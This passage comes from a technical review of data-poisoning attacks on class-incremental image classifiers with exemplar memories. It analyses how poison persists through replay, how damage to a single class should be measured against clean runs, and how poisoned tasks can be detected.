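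Perla and colleagues instead say that the negative values occur because the learners resisted the attack in early tasks and became vulnerable later. This explanation doesn't fit either reading. Early resistance would bring some of the differences close to zero, and later vulnerability would make others positive, so the average should still be positive.

The tables don't include forgetting values for clean runs, which would have resolved much of this. The supplement charts the final accuracy of clean and poisoned models side by side, but only for all classes combined.

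### How the images reach the memory

The abstract describes an attack on the exemplar set, but neither it nor the supplement states how the poisoned images get into that set, how many there are or which exemplars they replace. "Black-box" describes only how the attacker makes the poison, not how the attacker delivers it. Ariffin and colleagues, by contrast, state what their attacker can and cannot access.

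The number of poisoned exemplars matters because replacing most of the memory would leave the learner few genuine examples to rehearse, whatever the new images contained. Damage from poisoning 20 of 2,000 exemplars would be much stronger evidence that the alterations themselves do harm.

Whether the method is worth using depends on the attacker's route to the stored examples. An attacker who can overwrite them can usually change their labels too, and changing labels needs no surrogate model and probably does more damage. Adversarial examples would then make sense mainly against an owner who checks that images match their labels.

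If the attacker instead supplies training data, the selection rule has to choose the poisoned images for storage. Zhou and colleagues describe herding as a common rule and use it throughout their comparison. An image that transfers well has features unlike those of its own class, so herding may rank it low unless the victim has already learned during the task to group it with the rest of that class.

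### Adapting the method to one class

An attacker could use the method against a single target class $c$. The simplest way would be to replace only the exemplars of $c$ with altered images of $c$ that a model no longer recognizes as $c$. The class would lose much of its rehearsal. The alterations would not need to make the images resemble any particular other class, since any wrong answer would do.

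To send $c$ to a chosen label $d$, the attacker would alter images of $d$ until they resembled $c$ and store them under their correct label. This needs targeted transfer, and most targeted methods raise the surrogate's score for the class being imitated. But a surrogate that has never learned that class has no such score. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* addresses this case. An attacker who can guess the victim's classes could avoid the problem by training the surrogate on something close to $c$.

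The victim model also keeps changing after the attacker has made the images. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for adversarial examples at test time. Its method looks for alterations with a stable resemblance to the chosen class. It outperformed earlier methods by an average of 31.28% when the number of classes grew ninefold. The same idea might keep a poisoned exemplar misleading over several tasks, but the victim would keep training on that exemplar, which could cancel the effect.

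One could not tell from average forgetting whether either version worked. If one class lost 35 points, as in the earlier example, and the other 99 lost nothing, the average would rise by only 0.35 points, far less than the several-point differences Perla and colleagues found between surrogates.

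## What repeated replay does to the poison in later tasks

A poisoned image in memory can cause errors by changing the network's weights or, if the learner predicts from class averages, by moving one of those averages. Both effects depend on the image's label and on how many genuine exemplars counteract it.

### Poison in a class average

Suppose poison makes up a share $\rho$ of a class's exemplars. Let $\mu$ be the average feature vector of the genuine exemplars and $\nu$ that of the poisoned ones. Leaving aside iCaRL's rescaling to length 1, the learner's average for the class is

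$$(1-\rho)\mu + \rho\nu = \mu + \rho(\nu - \mu).$$

Poison therefore shifts the average by its share of the exemplars times the distance between the poisoned and genuine averages.

Whether this shift causes errors depends on its direction. A nearest-average classifier places the border between classes $c$ and $d$ halfway between their averages, which lie a distance $D$ apart. If memory holds images of $c$ labelled $d$, and the network still gives them the features of $c$, they pull the average of $d$ straight towards $c$. The border then lies only $(1-\rho)D/2$ from the average of $c$, and the classifier labels images of $c$ beyond it as $d$.

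The table shows the size of this effect in an invented example where the images of $c$ follow a bell curve along the line between the two averages. The standard deviation is $D/4$ for well-separated classes and $D/2$ for similar ones.

| Pictures of $c$ among the exemplars of $d$ | Images of $c$ labelled $d$, well-separated classes | Images of $c$ labelled $d$, similar classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
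| 5% | 2.9% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

With 100 test images per class, a 10% share would reduce the number of correct answers for $c$ by only one to three. Even a 50% share lowers accuracy on $c$ by about 15 points. To do more damage, the poison would also have to change the features.

Poison labelled as the target class $c$ moves the average of $c$ instead, and can easily move it in the wrong direction for the attacker. Pictures of $d$ labelled $c$ pull the average of $c$ towards $d$. The border also moves towards $d$, so $d$ loses images to $c$. To make $c$ lose images to $d$, the poison has to lie on the far side of $c$ from $d$. At a distance $D$ on that side, it would move the border as far as in the table, but herding is unlikely to select such outlying images.

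### Poison and the output layer

For an output layer, take a picture $z$ of the target class with the stored label $d$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. From the gradient given earlier, one training step on $z$ changes the lead of $c$ over $d$ on a test image $x$ by

$$-\eta\left[\,p_c(z) + 1 - p_d(z)\,\right]\varphi(z)^\top\varphi(x).$$

If $x$ has features similar to those of $z$, its score shifts towards the wrong class. This shift gets smaller as the model learns the wrong label. The bracket equals 1.85 when the model gives $z$ a probability of 0.9 for $c$ and 0.05 for $d$, and falls to 0.15 once these probabilities have swapped.

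A genuine exemplar $g$ of the target class pushes the other way, by

$$+\eta\left[\,1 - p_c(g) + p_d(g)\,\right]\varphi(g)^\top\varphi(x),$$

and it pushes harder as the poison begins to succeed. To see where the two forces balance, suppose the network cannot tell the pictures of $c$ apart, and that training includes $n$ of them with the label $c$ and $r$ with the label $d$. The loss is lowest when

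$$p_d = \frac{r}{n+r},$$

so the model predicts $d$ only if the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. Real pictures differ, so poison could still win for test images that resemble the planted exemplars more than the genuine ones.

Poison labelled $c$ does not push the output layer towards a wrong class in this way. Training on it increases the lead of $c$ as long as its features point in roughly the same direction as those of a test image of $c$. It can still do harm by replacing genuine exemplars, or by teaching the network to recognize $c$ by something that ordinary images of $c$ lack.

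### Why the damage need not build up

Repeated replay gives the poison many chances to affect the model. iCaRL makes 70 passes per task, so in the running example, a first-task image that stayed in memory to the end would be replayed 630 times after its own task. A single-pass learner that draws ten exemplars for every ten new images would replay it only about 22 times.

However, more passes bring the model closer to the balance between right and wrong labels without changing that balance. Storage does change it, usually against the attacker. Suppose that 100 of the 500 images labelled $d$ in the fourth task are really pictures of a first-task class $c$, and that the learner selects and discards exemplars at random:

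| Training on | Pictures of $c$ labelled $d$ | Pictures of $c$ labelled $c$ | Probability of $d$ at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 4 | 100 | 66–67 | 60% |
| Task 5 | about 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Task 10 | 4 or 5 | 22–23 | 17% |

The wrong labels outnumber the right ones only during the fourth task. Afterwards, the learner keeps a tenth of the images labelled $d$ but three-quarters of its exemplars of $c$, so later replay could repair much of the damage. Even if ten planted images filled the first ten places in the herding list for $d$, their probability of $d$ at balance would reach only about 31% in the tenth task.

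Several conditions would favour the attacker:

- Fewer exemplars per old class make each planted image count for more in an average, and leave fewer genuine exemplars to resist poison that arrives in later tasks.
- An attacker who can write to the memory can relabel the exemplars of $c$ themselves. Each change adds a wrong label and removes a right one, so changing just over half of them is enough to tip the balance.
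- Replaying the target class less often weakens the resistance without adding any poison. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) lowered the final accuracy of several replay learners by changing only which exemplars they replayed.

The effect of replay also depends on the learner's design. In iCaRL, distillation keeps replay from pushing a poisoned image towards its stored label again. In the example above, expandable DER's balanced retraining of the output layer in the fourth task would use only about 13 wrong labels and 66 or 67 right ones.

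Changes in the features can help either the attacker or the defender. If the network memorizes a mislabelled picture of $c$ as an isolated exception, that picture's features move towards $d$ and it stops pulling the average of $d$ towards $c$. But if the features of ordinary pictures of $c$ move with it, those pictures are much more likely to be misclassified as $d$.

Theory offers little guidance on these questions so far. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse learners that penalize changes to their weights. They prove that no such learner can be guaranteed to converge to the best model when an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed fraction of tasks in a way that shifts the data. If the attacker poisons only a limited number of tasks, a learner that checks consecutive updates against each other can still converge. They exclude memory-based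 learners because these are hard to analyse in a unified way. A memory would also make the distinction between rare and frequent attacks less clear, since poison from a single task can be replayed in all later ones.

### A fully poisoned class in a learner with 2,000 exemplars

Pawlak and colleagues report that when the learner keeps 2,000 exemplars, poisoning a single task lowers accuracy on that task but not on earlier or later ones.

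They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and blurred training images in the third task, leaving the labels correct. One version of the attack blurred both classes, and the other only one. The table compares a learner that replays exemplars during ordinary training with Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which stays close to its earlier outputs and stores no examples. The figures are changes in final accuracy from clean runs, in percentage points.

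| Classes blurred | Test images from | LwF, no memory | Replay with 2,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Earlier tasks | −3.2 | +0.8 |
| Both | Poisoned task | −10.3 | −74.8 |
| Both | Later tasks | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| One | Earlier tasks | −18.5 | −0.1 |
| One | Poisoned task | −8.3 | about −40 |
| One | Later tasks | −13.7 | +0.5 |

(The figure of about −40 follows from the averages reported for the other tasks and for all tasks together.)

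With a memory, accuracy on the task in which both classes were blurred ended at 0.0%, compared with 74.8% in the clean run. The sharp exemplars of older classes probably contributed, because training on blurred pictures of the new classes alongside sharp pictures of everything else makes blur an easy way to tell them apart. A sharp test image of a new class then looks like one of the other classes. Joint training on all classes gave almost the same result, with accuracy on the poisoned classes falling from 93.6% to 0.1%.

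The memory contained only clean images while the learner trained on the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee of a clean memory unrealistic because it depends on the attacker poisoning just one task. They do not report whether the learner stored blurred images afterwards, but results from GDumb, a second learner in the same experiment, suggest that it did. GDumb trains a fresh network on its memory alone, so it could have learned to associate blur with those classes only from stored images. When both classes were blurred, its accuracy on the poisoned task was 0.7% right after that task and 0.9% at the end, compared with 76.3% and 68.0% in the clean run.

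These results show that poisoned examples carrying a class's own label can ruin accuracy on that class in a learner that replays stored examples, while sparing the other classes. When only one class was blurred, accuracy on the pair was 49.0% immediately after training, about the accuracy expected if the model misclassified nearly every image of the blurred class and almost none of the other.

But the attack kept the model from ever learning to recognize sharp images of the blurred class, rather than making it forget a class it already knew. In tests with LwF, the loss was also negligible unless at least 90% of the images in the affected classes were corrupted. A modest number of genuine images may therefore be enough to protect a class.

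### Poison designed to make old tasks fail

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues claim in *BrainWash* that poison in a new task can cause forgetting even in learners with a memory. This seems to conflict with the replay experiment of Pawlak and colleagues, who found small effects on earlier tasks. But a BrainWash attacker knows much more, with access to the model's weights as well as the new task's data.

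The BrainWash attacker first uses the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for old training images. The attacker then adds faint noise to the new images, choosing the noise so that training on the altered images raises the model's error on the substitutes. A more cautious version of the attack is also designed to preserve accuracy on the new task.

Abbasi and colleagues simulate the victim as a learner that continues training with no protection against forgetting. In a real replay learner, genuine exemplars would counteract the noise, so the simulation omits the effect that matters most here. Their attack also targets a set of whole tasks, each with its own output layer, rather than a single class that competes with all the others.

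If the claim holds for replay learners, clean exemplars do not always protect old classes while the learner trains on carefully designed poison. But the claim would not show that this poison does further harm after it enters the memory, because the damage comes from training on the newest task.

### How long backdoors last

The longest-running evidence on poison across tasks comes from backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early broad comparison, tested 11 learners, including Experience Replay and iCaRL. Its main experiments used ten tasks of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently in each task. The attacker added a small checkerboard to some training images and labeled them as the current task's first class.

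When 5% of one task's data was poisoned, the backdoor spread to test images from other tasks, and it spread more easily to later tasks than to earlier ones. In a learner that replayed generated images, poison in the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks to nearly zero. Poison in the last task lowered accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks by about 30%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the learner has already learned about old classes competes with a trigger introduced later.

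Poisoning even 0.1% of one task's data cut elastic weight consolidation's average accuracy on triggered images by about 80%, to 14.48%. This was in an easier setting in which the possible labels stayed the same in every task.

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhong and colleagues suspect that learners forget the backdoor there along with everything else.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, found a similar loss of strength. They planted three ordinary backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks and tracked them in LwF and in a learner with generative replay. In their example, where the backdoors were meant to make the model label a dog as a cat, the attacks stopped working between the second and fourth tasks. But with LwF the three attacks succeeded 73% to 75% of the time on average over the five tasks, so the fading was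 gradual.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the strongest spread occurred on digits and both studies found weaker backdoors on photographs. Guo and colleagues also did not include learners that train on stored examples in their comparison, and replay could keep renewing the trigger in those learners.

Guo and colleagues also designed two backdoors to persist through later tasks. The first requires altered code that changes the loss in every task. The second requires control over how the model trains on one task, and places the backdoor in weights that later training changes little. It succeeded 82% to 95% of the time across 36 combinations of learner, network and dataset. Both attacks require far more control than an attacker who only supplies images would have, and neither depends on a planted exemplar staying in memory.

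One of the learners tested, A-GEM, keeps old examples but uses them to limit changes to the weights instead of mixing them into the training data, so its results do not directly show how the kind of replay studied here affects the poison. In a separate test on digits, the weights changed by an average of 9.52 under A-GEM and 3.93 under elastic weight consolidation, on Guo and colleagues' scale. Poison that survives only in the weights may therefore fade faster in replay learners unless stored examples renew it.

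Replay also counteracts a trigger less than it counteracts a one-class attack. The memory may contain hundreds of genuine pictures of old classes, but normally none of them combines the trigger with a correct label. In the balance above, $n$ is close to zero for the trigger, so a little poison can dominate. A one-class attack on ordinary images of $c$ has to overcome the exemplars of $c$. The success of backdoors at a poison rate of 0.1% is therefore weak evidence that a one-class attack would work with equally little poison.

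### Regenerated images and stored ones

Generative replay can turn a backdoor into ordinary forgetting. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) added triggers that vary with each image and gave the altered images wrong labels. During the poisoned task, the classifier learns to link the wrong labels to the triggers, so it still classifies ordinary images correctly. However, the generator often produces images without the triggers but with the wrong labels, and the classifier trains on these images in later tasks.

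The delay lets the attack pass a check made right after the poisoned task. When handwritten digits were learned in pairs, accuracy on each current task stayed near 100%, while accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25%. With CIFAR-10 classes learned in pairs, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, the same as without any replay. Flipping 25% of the labels instead exposed the attack at once, because accuracy on the current digit task dropped below 20% from the second task onwards.

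These attacks used a lot of poison. In the main experiments, 25% of each task's images had a trigger and a wrong label, and another 15% had a correct label and a trigger made for a different image. Reducing both shares to 5% left accuracy on past digit tasks above 70%. At the same 5% rates, an attacker whose surrogate model had a different architecture lowered that accuracy to 35%, so the effect of small amounts of poison is hard to predict.

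Kang and colleagues also measured how often the generator reproduced the triggers. When 90% of the training images carried an image-dependent trigger, only 40% of the generated images did. A fixed white square appeared in almost the same share of generated and training images. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that a generator reproduced their fixed checkerboard and even added it to digits from a task that contained no poison.

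An exemplar memory stores images unchanged, so the trigger and the wrong label stay together. Kang and colleagues point out that exact replay would therefore preserve the backdoor and leave accuracy on ordinary images high. Their method of delaying the damage would not work with such a memory, and a wrong label without a trigger could already do harm in the task where it arrived. To delay the harm, an attacker would have to rely on changes in the memory's composition, for example by planting images that herding ranks high enough to survive later cuts.

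## Measuring damage to one class across tasks

Researchers usually judge a continual learner by averages over whole tasks. An attack on one class barely changes those averages, so researchers have to track the target class separately. They need to measure its accuracy after every task, in both a poisoned run and a matching clean run. They also need to record which labels the learner assigns to that class's images and how accurate it is on every other class.

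### The accuracy matrix and its usual summaries

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a model on all tasks each time it finishes learning one. The results form a matrix in which $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on the test images of task $j$ after training through task $i$. Each row gives the model's accuracy on every task at one point in training, and each column shows how its accuracy on one task changes over time.

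After the last task $T$, the final average accuracy is

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}.$$

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

A negative value means that later training harmed earlier tasks. Forgetting is a similar measure with the opposite sign and a different starting point. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define it for a task, "or label", as the drop from its best earlier accuracy:

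$$f_j = \max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}.$$

The average of $f_j$ over the $T-1$ earlier tasks gives the forgetting of the whole model.

Forgetting and backward transfer both compare a task's final accuracy with an earlier one, but they start from different points. In an example by Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first task is 0.7 when it is learned, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after three further tasks. Forgetting is 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the initial 0.7. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) instead uses "backward transfer" for the average of the later accuracies, which would be 0.63 here. A study therefore needs to state its formula. Perla and colleagues' forgetting values, for instance, are hard to interpret because their starting point is ambiguous.

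Forgetting can also make a successful attack look harmless. Suppose that poison in a class's own task cuts its initial accuracy from 80% to 30%, and that the class ends at 20%. It has forgotten only 10 points, although it might have ended at 55% without the poison. Chaudhry and colleagues have a separate measure for failure to learn, which they call intransigence:

$$I_k = a_k^{*} - a_{k,k},$$

where $a_k^{*}$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a model trained on all the data so far at once. The two measures can point in opposite directions. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, plain training with no protection against forgetting did best on intransigence.

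*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) argues that a drop in accuracy is not always forgetting, because it can also come from confusion between similar classes. A model trained to recognize wolves will make more mistakes on them once dogs are added as a class, even if it has forgotten nothing about wolves. An attack study can control for this by comparing the poisoned run with a clean run, since both add the same dogs.

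If the model receives the task's identity during testing, it can never assign an image of the target class a destination label from another task, so the attack would seem to fail however well it had worked.

### Measures for an attack on one class

The summaries above become more useful if the matrix has a column for each class instead of each task, which gives ten rows and 100 columns in the running example. The main measure is then the drop $\Delta_c(i)$ defined in the formal goal, computed after every task $i$ and not only at the end. If the attacker wants a particular destination label $d$, the matching measure is $E_{c\to d}(i)$, the share of class $c$'s images that receive $d$ in the poisoned run minus the share in the clean run. Without the subtraction, the measure for an attack that aims to get cars labeled "truck" would also count the cars that the clean model labels "truck".

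*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) offers a model for measuring harm to other classes, although it studies ordinary training without tasks. Its attacks make a classifier fail on a chosen group of natural inputs, with no trigger, and it reports the damage to that group and the collateral damage to everything else separately, both on unseen test data. In class-incremental learning, collateral damage should include both the average of $\Delta_j(i)$ over the other classes and the largest single value, because small gains in several classes can hide a serious loss in another when only the average is reported. Reports should also give separate figures for the destination class and for classes that resemble the target, since these seem the most likely to suffer.

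The final measure is how long the damage lasts. If the attacker poisons task $p$, one can count the consecutive tasks after $p$ for which the drop $\Delta_c(i)$ stays above a threshold. Researchers should fix the threshold before seeing the results and set it higher than the differences that arise by chance.

### A worked example

Suppose that an attacker poisons the fourth task of the running example to damage a class from the first. The figures below are invented.

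| Tasks completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 80% | 76% | 72% | 69% | 66% | 64% | 61% | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| Poisoned run | 80% | 76% | 72% | 50% | 44% | 38% | 33% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Drop, in points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 33 | 35 |

In the poisoned run, forgetting on the class reaches 60 points by the end. Based on the clean run, 25 of these points are ordinary forgetting and 35 are due to the attack. With a threshold of 10 points, the damage survives all six later tasks. If later replay had repaired the class, so that the drop was 12 points after the fifth task and 4 after the sixth, the damage would have survived only one later task.

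Now suppose the clean model labels 5 of the class's 100 test images as $d$ after the tenth task, and the poisoned model labels 33 as $d$. The destination label then accounts for 28 of the 35 lost points. The other 7 go to labels the attacker did not choose.

This damage barely changes the usual summary metrics. If no other class changes, the average over all 100 classes falls by 0.35 points, as in the earlier example. The average over the ten classes in the affected class's task falls by 3.5 points, and backward transfer, which averages over nine earlier tasks, falls by 0.39 points.

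Backdoors are hard to notice because ordinary test images lack the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoor success rates of 97% to 100% in ordinary training, while accuracy on normal handwritten digits changed by at most 1.15 points. A table of results for each class would expose damage to one class that average accuracy can hide, but it could still look normal after a backdoor attack.

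### How much of a drop could be chance

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a model's true accuracy on a class is $q$, the standard error of the measured accuracy on $n$ test images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

The standard errors of the example's 80%, 55% and 20% accuracies are 4.0, 5.0 and 4.0 points. If the 55% and 20% were measured independently, their difference would have a standard error of 6.4 points.

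Both runs use the same test images, however, so researchers can compare them image by image. Suppose the poisoned model gets 37 images wrong that the clean model gets right, and 2 right that the clean model gets wrong. The drop is again 35 points, but its standard error is now 5.2. A drop that large could not plausibly be due to which test images happened to be chosen, though a drop of 5 points easily could.

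Training also adds randomness. If the clean and poisoned runs use the same seed, they start from the same weights and can process the images in the same order. But once the first poisoned image changes the weights, the runs diverge, and some of the later differences between them are unrelated to the attack's design. Researchers can estimate how large these differences are by comparing clean runs with different seeds. They could also add a control run like the one suggested earlier, with unaltered images in place of the poisoned ones.

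Repeating the experiment with several seeds averages out much of this randomness, but every seed uses the same 100 test images of the target class, so some sampling error remains. Testing several target classes adds test images and shows whether the attack works on more than one class. Each target class needs its own poisoned runs, but all of them can share the same clean runs. Ten target classes and five seeds would take 50 poisoned runs and five clean runs.

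Collateral damage is harder to measure, because the formal goal sets a limit for every other class. Suppose the attack does no harm to the other 99 classes, and that for each class the two runs disagree on 20 images by chance. Each measured difference then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the largest apparent drop among the 99 classes would average about 11 points. A single pair of runs therefore could not establish that a drop of that size came from the attack, or that every class stayed within a tolerance of 2 points. A fair baseline is the largest drop between two clean runs.

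### Some classes fade faster without any attack

The clean run matters even more because classes from the same task can be forgotten to very different degrees. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured this in learners that store the same number of randomly chosen exemplars for every class. These learners use plain replay, drawing half of each training batch from the new data and half from memory. They sampled 1,200 training stages from many combinations of class order, memory size and random seed, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

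They divide each class's loss by its initial accuracy:

$$\frac{A_c^{\text{init}} - A_c(i)}{A_c^{\text{init}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no forgetting, and 1 means the model has forgotten the class completely. In the example above, the target class would score 0.31 in the clean run and 0.75 in the poisoned run.

The results for the second task are the most useful here, because all the old classes then come from the first task. On average, the most and least forgotten classes differed by 0.59 on CIFAR-100 and by 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. When Tamajo and colleagues split the classes into more and less forgotten halves, the averages of the halves still differed by 0.25 and 0.28, respectively.

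Their CIFAR-100 results for tasks of ten classes are closest to the running example. The table gives the gaps after the second task. The conversion to points assumes every class started at 80%.

| Exemplars per class | Most against least forgotten class | In points | More against less forgotten half | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.17 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 41 | 0.25 | 20 |
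| 40 | 0.62 | 50 | 0.31 | 25 |

With 200 exemplars per class, as in the running example during its second task, two classes that started out equal could end up 28 points apart without any attack. With 100, the gap would exceed the 35 points from the invented attack. By the tenth task the running example has only 22 or 23 exemplars per class, fewer than in any of these tests, so its classes may diverge further, though Tamajo and colleagues did not test beyond three tasks.

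Part of the gap comes from the small test sets. If ten classes all truly fell from 80% to 60%, the largest and smallest measured drops could still differ by about 20 percentage points because of sampling error with 100 test images per class. But most of the unevenness on CIFAR-100 is probably real, because Tamajo and colleagues could predict it from what happened during training. Their best predictor measures how far the gradient from a class's stored exemplars differs from the gradient its full training set would give, in the direction that hurts that class. Its rank correlation with forgetting averaged 0.86 in the second task on CIFAR-100 and 0.63 on Tiny-ImageNet. Sampling error in the test set could not produce such a correlation, since the predictor uses no test images.

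The damage to a class also depends on which new classes the model learns. Classes that suffered more interference from the new data tended to have exemplars that represented them less well during training. This correlation held when Tamajo and colleagues repeated the same training stage with different new classes. A class may therefore be fragile in one sequence of tasks but not in another, and an attack that works in one order may fail in a different one. A clean run is a valid comparison only if it has the same classes in the same order as the poisoned run.

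### How the choice of target can inflate success

An evaluator who picks a fragile class can overstate an attack's success in two ways. Without a clean run for comparison, the evaluator counts ordinary forgetting as damage from the poison. Even with a clean run, the same poison may do more harm to a fragile class, because more of its images lie close to a border with another class. However, a class whose accuracy has already fallen to 10% can lose only 10 more points, so the largest drops probably come from classes that the clean model still recognizes fairly well, but by a small margin.

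*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also found that, in ordinary training, some groups of inputs are much easier to attack than others. The success of the strongest attacks was closely related to the difference in loss between the clean model and a model that misclassifies the group. In the mole attacks described earlier, for example, the largest drop on one CIFAR-10 model was about 20 times the average over all pairs of classes.

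Picking the class with the largest drop after seeing the results exaggerates the attack's effect, even if all classes are equally robust. If an attack has no effect and each measured drop has a standard error of 5 points, the largest of ten drops will be about 8 points on average. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses a better method, averaging success over ten randomly selected pairs of target and poison.

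An attacker, unlike an evaluator, can pick the weakest class. The attack's best result on any class is therefore relevant to an owner who wants to know the worst case, provided the attacker could have identified that class in advance. Researchers can test this by choosing the class with one set of random seeds and measuring the damage with another.

### The sustainable attack success rate

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, whose test-time attack came up earlier, also provides a single measure of success over many later tasks. The attacker has the first model and the names of all classes, and designs one faint pattern $\delta$ to add to any image. The aim is for the first model and all its later versions to give the altered images a chosen label $y$. (The paper calls $y$ the "target class", which here would be the destination label.)

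The ordinary attack success rate is the share of altered test images that one model labels $y$. The sustainable attack success rate averages this over all $M$ versions of the model:

$$\mathrm{SASR} = \frac{1}{MC}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\left[f_i(x_j+\delta)=y\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the model after task $i$ and $x_1,\dots,x_C$ are the test images.

To use the idea for poisoned exemplars, one would drop the pattern, test only images of the target class $c$, subtract the clean run and start counting after the poisoned task $p$:

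$$S_{c\to d} = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{i=p+1}^{T}E_{c\to d}(i).$$

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can average $\Delta_c(i)$ instead. In the worked example, that gives 29.2 points over the six later tasks.

The average also depends on which model it starts from. The original rate includes the first model, which the attacker holds while designing the pattern, so it partly measures success against a model that has not changed. Averaged over CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, the rate was 39.9%. Leaving out the first model lowered it to 35.45%. (The paper does not state which datasets the second figure covers, but on CIFAR-100 alone it would imply a success rate above 100% against the first model.) For a poisoning attack, including the task in which the poison arrives would mix immediate harm with lasting harm.

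An average also hides when the damage occurs. An attack that diverts 60% of the target class's images for three tasks and none for the next three has the same average as one that diverts 30% throughout, even though the first has stopped working. The average should therefore appear alongside the results for each task.

In the same paper, the attack's average success over five learners on CIFAR-100 ranged from 18.2% with "cloud" as the chosen label to 87.2% with "bicycle". Five of the ten labels averaged below 50%, contrary to the paper's claim that every label averaged above it. The tests of fainter patterns and of four defences used only "skyscraper", whose average of 77.4% was well above the overall average of 50%. Those tests may therefore make the attack look stronger than it would be with a typical label.

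### What a study should report

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* found that the results of poisoning attacks are highly sensitive to the way researchers test them. Sharshar and colleagues note that studies of continual learning rarely report an attack's budget, visibility and impact together. For an attack on one class through stored exemplars, a study should report at least the following:

- The accuracy of the target class after every task, in both the clean and the poisoned runs, with the number of test images and seeds.
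- The share of its images that receive the destination label in each run, if the attacker wants a particular one.
- The change in accuracy for every other class, next to the changes between two clean runs.
- How the researchers chose the target and destination classes, with results for all the pairs they tried.
- How many poisoned samples the attacker submitted, how many were in memory after each task and which exemplars they replaced.
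- The order of the classes, the size of the memory, the rule for selecting exemplars and the rule for assigning labels.
- What the attacker knew and could change, and whether the model received the task's identity at test time.

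## Detecting and removing poisoned exemplars

The owner of a deployed learner has no clean run to compare it with, so they have to look for signs of poison in the data, the memory or the model itself. They can check before the learner accepts a task, when it selects exemplars, while it stores them or after training. Early checks can protect both the weights and the memory, while later ones can clean the memory but may leave damage in the weights.

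Pawlak and colleagues cite only two earlier poisoning defences for continual learners, both designed against backdoors. Most of the methods below were therefore developed for related problems.

### Before the learner accepts a task

The earliest check is to run the current model on the new images before training and flag those it confidently assigns to an old class. In iCaRL this adds almost no computation, because the algorithm already records these scores for distillation. Mislabelled pictures of the target class, images altered to resemble it and natural moles would tend to score high for an old class. But many clean pictures of a new class that looks like an old one, such as trucks that arrive after cars, would also tend to score high, and the learner needs those to find the border between the two classes. This proposal is based on how the attacks work, not on an experiment.

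Accuracy on the new classes is a weak indicator of poisoning. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a model's owner usually has to take validation images from the same delivery of data as the training images, so poison affects both. In their tests, models trained on a blurred task scored reasonably well on blurred validation images but much worse on clean test images.

Their own detector compares the model before and after it trains on a task. The learner saves its weights, trains on the task and runs both versions of the model on the task's data. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the activations (the layer's outputs) and measures the distance $v_\ell$ between the two averages. It then adds up these distances layer by layer and measures how steeply the total rises. If the layers are one unit apart on the graph, the angle $\beta$ of the rise satisfies

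$$\tan\beta = \frac{v_2 + v_3 + \dots + v_L}{L-1},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The detector thus tests whether training changed the later layers more than usual. Its threshold comes from one early task that the owner trusts, trained with several random seeds. If a later task exceeds the threshold, the learner restores the saved weights and skips the task. In iCaRL, this test could run just before the learner selects exemplars, which would keep the task's images out of the memory too.

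Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes:

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Tasks found, all classes blurred | Tasks found, half the classes blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle from the trusted task | 2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile of those angles | 2% | 85% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

The paper describes a test set in which 8% of tasks were poisoned, but the published scores fit 20 poisoned and 45 clean tasks, or 31% poisoned. The difference affects how far an owner can trust an alarm. With the 75th percentile and half-blurred tasks, 64% of alarms were correct in the test, but only about 26% would be if 8% of tasks were poisoned.

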